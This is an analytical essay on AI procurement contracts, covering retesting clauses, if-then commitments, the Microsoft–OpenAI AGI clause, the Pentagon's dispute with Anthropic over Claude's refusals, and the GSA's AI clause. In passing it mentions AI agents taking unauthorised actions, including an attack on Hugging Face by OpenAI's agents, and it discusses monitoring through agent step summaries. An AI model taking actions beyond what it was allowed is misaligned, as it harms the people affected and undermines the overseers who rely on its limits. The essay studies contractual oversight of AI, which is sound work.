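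A longer contract could require a review every six months. English courts generally won't enforce a bare promise to negotiate in good faith, as the House of Lords held in *Walford v Miles* (1992), and American courts are divided. The review clause therefore needs a rule for what happens if the parties disagree. If the old test stays in force, a developer whose models pass it easily has no reason to agree to a new one. If deliveries stop until the parties agree, the buyer can demand almost anything. The contract could instead require an independent expert to choose one side's final proposal, unchanged. Both sides would then have a reason to be moderate, because the expert will probably reject the more extreme proposal.

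#### Notice and retesting

Reviews on fixed dates miss changes made between them, so a buyer may want notice of every change to the model and a new test before the change takes effect. The main difficulty is defining a change. New weights obviously count, but new instructions from the developer, an extra tool, a weaker filter or a larger computing budget can alter behaviour just as much without changing the weights.

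A full retest after every change could be expensive. With 3,000 scenarios at $20 each, one retest would cost $60,000, and a developer that updates its model every two weeks would spend about $1.6 million a year. The contract could require a short test of 300 scenarios after small changes, and the full test only if the model fails six or more of them. The short test would almost certainly detect an increase in the failure rate from 0.5% to 5%, but it would miss an increase from 0.5% to 1% more than 90% of the time.

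Small changes can add up. Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 0.5% to 1.5%, though none would look alarming compared with the previous version. The evaluator should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed the full test, and run the full test at least every few months, whatever the short tests show.

#### Outside standards

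A contract can refer to a standard that a third party maintains, such as a testing institute's guidelines "as amended from time to time". The buyer then gets improvements to the standard without renegotiating, but also any changes that weaken it. Referring to the developer's own framework is worse, because the developer can then change the contract's terms on its own. If a customer had signed a contract in January 2026 requiring Anthropic to follow its policy "as amended", the pause requirement would have disappeared from the contract a month later. Naming the version in force at signing would have kept the pause requirement, but also any mistakes in that version.

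The buyer could ask for whichever version is stricter. That works for numerical requirements, but a new version may require more testing and less security, and then the parties have to argue about which is stricter. The body that maintains the standard may also abandon it, as OpenAI did with its two recommended coding benchmarks, so the parties should agree in the contract on who chooses a replacement.

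#### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rely on conditional promises. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, delaying the model if necessary. A buyer and a developer can agree on such a term years before anyone knows which model will reach X. The developer also avoids paying for safeguards that its current models don't need.

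The trigger has to come well before the danger, because a developer tests only at intervals and needs time to build the safeguard. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month. Suppose a test of dangerous skills moved at that speed, the real danger began at 60%, the developer tested every three months and the safeguard took four months to build. The trigger should then be no higher than

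60 − 6.6 × (3 + 4) ≈ 14%

Progress is rarely that steady, so a careful buyer would set it even lower. The developer would object, perhaps rightly, that it was paying for protection against a model that was still far from dangerous.

An if-then term also covers only the capabilities its drafters anticipated. The safeguard it requires can become outdated as easily as the test, for example if the safeguard is a text filter and the model now writes and runs its own programs.

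### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

For almost seven years, a large commercial contract depended on a capability of this kind. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes a clause that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. It divided commercial rights and required no safety tests, but it had the same structure as an if-then commitment.

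Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces nearly the same words to OpenAI's 2018 charter and argues that a contract needs something more concrete.

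Suppose an AI system outperforms people in 550 of 1,000 occupations, but those occupations account for only 45% of all wages. The system meets the definition if "most" refers to occupations, but not if it refers to pay. The definition also leaves open whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one, and whether manual work counts.

Some Microsoft executives reportedly considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft accepted it anyway because it was so far behind on AI, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism. Microsoft's dependence later grew. In 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft grew far more powerful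 as a result. Nadella told the court that the investment was a "one-way door".

#### A definition based on profit

The companies added a second test, known as "Sufficient AGI", when Microsoft made that investment in 2023. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The Decoder puts Microsoft's share of that maximum at $92 billion at the time, and Willison cites a report of about $100 billion for all the early investors.

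This test was hard to apply even though it included a number. OpenAI's AI only had to be capable of earning the money, so somebody would have had to forecast future prices, costs and competition. A mediocre model with no rivals might pass a test that a much better model with many rivals would fail. Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method, so OpenAI's board could no longer settle this test alone, although it could still declare AGI under the original definition.

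By mid-2025 the two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was. Sam Altman suggested that it was close, while Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as a different test. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. Microsoft might well have challenged that in court, where a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

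#### The expert panel

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval for its corporate restructuring. Microsoft withheld it as leverage, and reportedly wanted OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and extend Microsoft's rights beyond 2030. Microsoft got part of what it wanted. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Fortune notes that OpenAI could previously decide alone. The table shows how much depended on the decision before and after each amendment.

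| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | OpenAI could end it at AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |

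Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $20 billion, those payments would be about $4 billion a year, so OpenAI would save that much each year by convincing the panel that it had reached AGI.

The companies did not announce who would appoint the panel, how many members it would have, what it could inspect or how quickly it had to decide. A safety contract would need to settle all of this. Access may be the hardest of these to settle. Microsoft had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, yet its teams found it difficult to learn how OpenAI's reasoning techniques worked. Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI work, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations.

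The panel also had a role only if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. This suited a contract in which OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft feared that it would do so too early. Under a safety contract, reaching the capability would oblige the developer to add safeguards, so it would usually gain by saying nothing. A panel that could act only after the developer's declaration might therefore never act.

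A safety version might therefore read:

> 1. If a Model scores 14% or higher on Test Z, the Developer will apply Safeguard S before anyone outside the company uses the Model.
> 2. The Developer, the Buyer or Evaluator E may ask the Panel to decide whether a Model has reached the capability that Test Z is meant to measure, whatever its score.
> 3. The Developer and the Buyer will each appoint one member of the Panel, and those two will appoint the third. All three will have the same access to the Model as the Developer's own testers.
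> 4. The Panel will decide within 30 days. Until then, the Developer will apply Safeguard S.

The second term deals with outdated tests. The fourth removes the developer's reason to delay, but it also lets a buyer hold up a launch with a weak objection. For the largest developers, a month's delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the contract should probably limit the buyer to one request per model and let the chair dismiss a groundless one within a few days. Courts are generally reluctant to overturn an expert's decision when the parties have agreed to be bound by it, so the choice of the third member is particularly important.

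#### The end of the clause

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but took no legal action.

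Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the contract again. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

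OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider and a cap on its payments to Microsoft, set at $38 billion according to an unnamed source in Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and an announcement about AGI can't end the payments it receives. Each company had also become easier for the other to replace, because OpenAI was buying computing power from Amazon and Oracle and Microsoft was developing its own advanced models, as HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes.

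This history fits the economic theory fairly well. OpenAI got the right to decide whether it had reached AGI at a time when Microsoft was behind and needed its technology. Microsoft later weakened that right by using its veto over OpenAI's restructuring, an unrelated matter. A developer could get a safety term removed in the same way if it controls something else the buyer badly needs, such as early access to its next model.

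OpenAI and Microsoft could change their contract quickly because only two parties had to agree. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025. The contract kept up with events far better than a fixed five-year agreement would have, but it did so by dropping the one term meant to protect third parties.

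### Who can change a term

If one party can update a term alone, it can also weaken it. A developer might replace a hard test with an easy one, and a buyer that wants a model with fewer restrictions might waive a safeguard. American courts may also refuse to enforce a promise that the party making it can change whenever it likes, because that party has not committed to anything.

One solution is to let the developer tighten a safeguard at any time, but require the buyer's consent and the evaluator's approval to loosen it. But bad rules would then pile up. If a developer adds a monthly test that turns out to be useless, it has to keep running the test or pay the buyer to let it stop. A sensible developer would therefore hesitate to add experimental safeguards. Letting each new safeguard expire, perhaps after a year, would reduce this problem, as long as the original safeguards did not expire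 too.

The parties could also fix some parts of a term and leave others open. For example, the contract could fix the limit on unauthorised actions, the sanction and the person who decides disputes, while the evaluator could replace the test. A new test may be harder or easier, however, so the evaluator would have to adjust the limit. It could run both tests on the last approved model. If that model fails 0.5% of the old scenarios and 2% of the new ones, a limit of 1% on the old test corresponds roughly to

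1% × (2 / 0.5) = 4%

on the new one. This assumes that the two failure rates rise and fall together, which may not be true of a different kind of model. A buyer would also find it awkward to explain why it had raised the limit from 1% to 4%, even though the standard was the same.

Flexible terms can also cause resentment. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) suggests that people judge what they get by what they think the contract entitled them to. A flexible contract leaves room for both sides to feel cheated, and a party that feels cheated does only what the other side can enforce. A developer that resents a new test could pass it but stop volunteering information about problems the test doesn't cover. A rigid contract causes less resentment, but its test may stop measuring anything useful. For AI, an outdated test is probably the greater danger, at least in contracts that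 last longer than a year.

None of these rules helps if both sides want a weaker term, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did. The contract could require consent from an outsider, such as a regulator or testing institute, for some changes. It could also give the people it protects a right to enforce the term. Under American and English law, once those people have relied on that right, the parties generally can't change it without their consent, unless the contract provides otherwise. Good changes would then need outside consent too, and a testing institute with a small staff might take longer to approve a new test than developers take to release a new model.

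## What have US government contracts for AI required so far?

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which sets the general rules for how agencies buy AI. It directs agencies to favour American AI, avoid depending on one supplier, protect government data and track a system's performance after buying it. It also encourages performance-based methods, but each agency chooses its own standards and tests, so the memorandum does not set a safety score for suppliers to reach.

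M-25-22 binds agencies, so a developer has no obligations under it until an agency writes them into a contract. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and requires them to assess the impact of their riskiest systems. Much of the responsibility for safety therefore falls on the agency, which needs the supplier's documents and test results to make those assessments.

The rules against dependence on one supplier may indirectly help safety, because an agency that can easily switch models can more credibly threaten to terminate a contract. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) connects M-25-22 with a later requirement that suppliers let agencies export their data in standard formats.

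The Trump administration's first specific demand of AI models concerned politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, only if the models follow the two "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The following month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule. The officials quoted in FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* mentioned accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias, but not dangerous capabilities.

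### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about restrictions on the buyer. In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. Anthropic later held one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts. It was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

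In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.

The government's main argument was about authority. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to "a tech company". The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse an order during an operation.

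Anthropic said it had been open about its two limits and would supply Claude for everything else. A promise to stay within the law would not have replaced those limits, because the buyer partly controls the law. For instance, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can rewrite. The government's objection is also reasonable up to a point, since few armies would want to ask a supplier's permission during a war.

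Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, though contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

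The Pentagon could have terminated Anthropic's contract for convenience, which would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million in future work. The designation also cost Anthropic business from other defence contractors. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has verified that figure, but if it is roughly right, the designation cost Anthropic at least ten times the contract's ceiling. The designation does not seem to have put off investors, who bought $81.3 billion of shares when the company went public in November.

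#### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each action in a different court. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's wider ban. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this mainly financial and gave more weight to the Pentagon's control of its technology during an armed conflict. Another developer seeking an urgent order against the military would probably face the same argument.

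The final rulings went in opposite directions, partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage it, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
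| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | Three judges upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
| Anthropic's free speech claim | Succeeded | Failed |

Judge Lin found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary committing sabotage. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the DC Circuit majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and a disagreement over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the Pentagon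 could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor has to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

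Neither ruling, as reported, found that Anthropic had broken its contract or that the two restrictions were invalid. The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude the company, not whether a developer may limit a customer's use of its model. A developer can still put such a limit into a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon agrees to it. But the D.C. Circuit treated the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not as punishment for the company's views on AI policy. While that ruling stands, a developer that insists on a restriction risks losing both the contract and its business with other defence contractors.

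The majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover much more than Anthropic's two restrictions. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents has also changed what its product does, and under this reading its good intentions don't matter. The Pentagon would still have to show that the refusal created a risk to national security. That would be hard for most ordinary safeguards, but it might be easier for one that blocked legitimate research on chemical defence.

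Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth did not give the required notice and chance to respond, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on fair procedure, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

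The government opposed Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough to justify one (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request apparently still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, but that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

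### The GSA's contract clause

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court, the GSA was writing a standard clause for AI contracts, numbered 552.239-7001. It published a draft on 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth's determination. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the dispute as background to the draft. But Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) reports that the GSA had already circulated a version in January, so the GSA did not write the whole clause in response to the dispute.

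The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also provided that the AI "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights.

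Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids profiling people by their political opinions, and an agency with legal authority to do such profiling asks the model for it. Under the March draft, the supplier would have had to remove, for that agency, any filter outside the model that blocked the request, but could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training. The D.C. Circuit later treated this second kind of restriction as manipulation.

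The draft did not define "discretionary policies". A developer's safety framework could easily count as one, since it is voluntary. An agency with a lawful purpose might then have been able to demand that the developer remove classifiers that block questions about biological weapons. The developer would have had a better argument for keeping a safeguard that a statute required, because it would have had no discretion to remove it.

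The GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June and issued the final clause on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. The table tracks the clause's main safety terms across versions. The June column lists changes highlighted in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the last column draws mainly on Legal 500 and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

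| Term | March draft | Main change in June | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned, but no duty to retrain the model | GSA pulled back the licence for any lawful purpose | A licence to use the model; Will and Legal 500 mention no ban on refusals |
| Government's own benchmarks | Allowed at any time, and the government can keep them secret | – | Government may run automated assessments, including of safety |
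| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | – | Within seven days |
| Notice of model changes | Reasonable effort to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before replacing the old one, or 15 days for a minor one | – | 30 days before a material change, or five business days after a model's provider announces its withdrawal |
| Suspension | Until the supplier deals with the problem | None | At any time |
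| Chance to cure before termination | None in the clause | Written notice and a chance to cure | Will and Legal 500 mention none |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs if it breached the unbiased AI principles | GSA added a cap | Supplier pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

The final clause has no cure step of its own, but it probably still leaves suppliers some protection. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause supplements the standard commercial terms rather than replacing them. Contracting officers would therefore still have to send the cure notice that the FAR requires before most terminations for cause.

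The seven-day notice is the term closest to an ordinary safety commitment. It covers material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make the model less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the change. A supplier that weakened a filter on 1 November, noticed the effect on 20 November and reported it on 27 November would have complied, even though the agency would have used the weaker model for almost four weeks. Requiring a test before each update would prevent most of that delay.

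The supplier may also know less about the model than the developer does. Many agencies buy AI from a company that builds its product on someone else's model, and this company owes the notice even if it does not control the model. It has to get the information from the developer, so it needs a similar promise in its contract with the developer.

The 25% cap makes termination less of a deterrent. On a $4 million order, the supplier would pay at most $1 million towards removing the AI. If removal cost $1.5 million, the agency would pay the other $500,000. If the price is very low, the supplier would pay almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1 for a year, and a cap of 25% of that price would be 25 cents.

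#### Objections and revisions

Much of the industry's criticism concerned data, ownership and foreign components. The March draft banned AI components that non-US companies made, developed or controlled. In June the GSA replaced the ban with a duty to use American models as much as possible. The final clause also does not require the foreign-control rules to be passed down to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exemption does not cover models with only public weights.

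The GSA also narrowed the clause. The March draft applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general, but the final version applies only if an LLM handles government data and is a material feature of what the government is buying. It generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office.

Companies that supply other people's models had a stronger complaint about safety duties. The software trade group BSA argued that many of them would be unable to comply and that the clause should apply mainly to LLM developers. Nvidia argued that duties should apply to whoever handles the data, regardless of who created the model. The GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach, requiring contractors to pass duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. But it kept the main contractor responsible, so the agency can hold one company to account, even if that company cannot fix the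 model itself.

The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence in June but wanted a phased timetable. The GSA allowed three weeks between issuing the final clause and making it mandatory for its new solicitations. It also kept the rule that the clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms, which Mondaq expects to remain a concern for industry.

Civil society groups mostly objected to the unbiased AI principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups criticised them in a joint letter. The June draft had required neutral models free of "ideological dogmas". The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and indicate uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it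 reflected how unworkable the principles were, both technically and as contract terms.

The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she does not know exactly what the phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement, but thinks an administration with a political agenda could interpret even "reasonable efforts" broadly.

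An article in Lawfare pointed out that the June draft protected "government usage context" without defining it. This objection led to a useful definition in the final clause: information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works. Tillipman had proposed a similar test at a GSA listening session in July.

#### Missing safety targets

The March draft contained no numerical safety target and no baseline, and Will and Legal 500 describe none in the final clause. The numbers they give are deadlines and the 25% cap.

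The final clause does specify a result, a model that answers factual questions accurately, but the supplier promises only reasonable efforts to achieve it. A dispute would therefore be about how hard the supplier tried. A supplier that had worked carefully could comply even if its model got 10% of its answers wrong, while one that had done no testing might be in breach even if its model got only 1% wrong.

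The March draft gave the government the right to run its own tests, which is a good start on a plan for checking compliance. Officials could test the system their staff actually used, with its normal settings, and suppliers had to provide the tools for doing so automatically. The government could also keep its benchmarks secret. But the draft did not require agencies to run any tests, and it did not specify how many questions to ask or what score counted as a failure.

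Suspension is the clause's strongest sanction because an agency can use it immediately. In the final version, it no longer depends on poor performance. This helps an agency that discovers an unforeseen danger, but it gives the supplier less reason to improve its safety results, since the agency can suspend a model that passes every test and keep using one that fails. A supplier has a clearer reason to improve when a stated failure rate triggers suspension.

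An agency could fill these gaps in an individual order. It could specify the sample test for unauthorised actions described earlier and agree to suspend any agent that failed. The GSA could not easily set one limit for every agency, because an agent that changes payment records needs a stricter limit than a chatbot that summarises public reports.

The clause also requires little reporting of incidents outside the government. Suppliers must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, but only if it affects an LLM used in the contract and may affect government data. OpenAI therefore probably wouldn't have had to tell a federal customer about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

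The terms on human oversight are more useful. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the government must have "commercially reasonable means" to oversee and intervene in a model's work. If the model works through intermediate steps, as agents do, officials must be able to obtain a summary of the recorded steps. An agency could check these summaries for unauthorised actions and use them to measure how often the model fails in real work. However, the summaries need not explain the model's internal reasoning and could leave out a step that an investigator needs.

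### Terms that remove safeguards

The GSA can change its suppliers' terms more easily than most customers can. It adds a new clause to existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification, a standard amendment that it sends to every supplier. In May, when the GSA still expected to use an earlier draft of the clause, Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) explained that suppliers would have 60 days to accept. Officials rarely grant exceptions, and the GSA can decline to extend the contract of a supplier that has not accepted. The final clause was due to enter the Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

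The same procedure could spread a good safety test to hundreds of suppliers, or remove a safeguard from all of their products. The second possibility is realistic, because the March draft required suppliers to tell the government about weaker safeguards while banning them from applying safeguards from their own policies. The GSA pulled back the broad licence after industry objected, but a later administration could propose it again.

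Other standard terms limit what a supplier can do if it thinks an agency is misusing its model. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the GSA's terms for commercial products. A supplier may not suspend the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the agreement must keep supplying the product while it pursues a claim. It can get a court order against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one.

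If a developer discovers that an agency is using its model for mass surveillance, which their contract forbids, the developer has to keep the model running and file a claim unless the contract lets it cut off access. The surveillance could continue while the claim is pending. The developer may win some money, but it would struggle to prove a financial loss. The people under surveillance usually would not be able to sue under the contract.

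A developer could avoid this problem by training the model to refuse, as Anthropic did, but the D.C. Circuit counted that as a reason for the Pentagon to exclude the company. A developer that sells to the military must therefore choose between a contractual restriction it can barely enforce and a trained refusal that may lose it the customer. If it has enough bargaining power, it could negotiate a right to suspend access for a named use.

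The GSA's terms also restrict changes to a supplier's commercial agreement after the contract begins. The supplier can make minor changes alone, but both sides must agree to any change that alters the government's rights, raises prices or lowers the overall level of service. So a developer would probably need the agency's consent to drop a safety promise from its agreement or to add a new ban on surveillance. A developer that wants to keep a safeguard therefore has to get it into the contract at the start.
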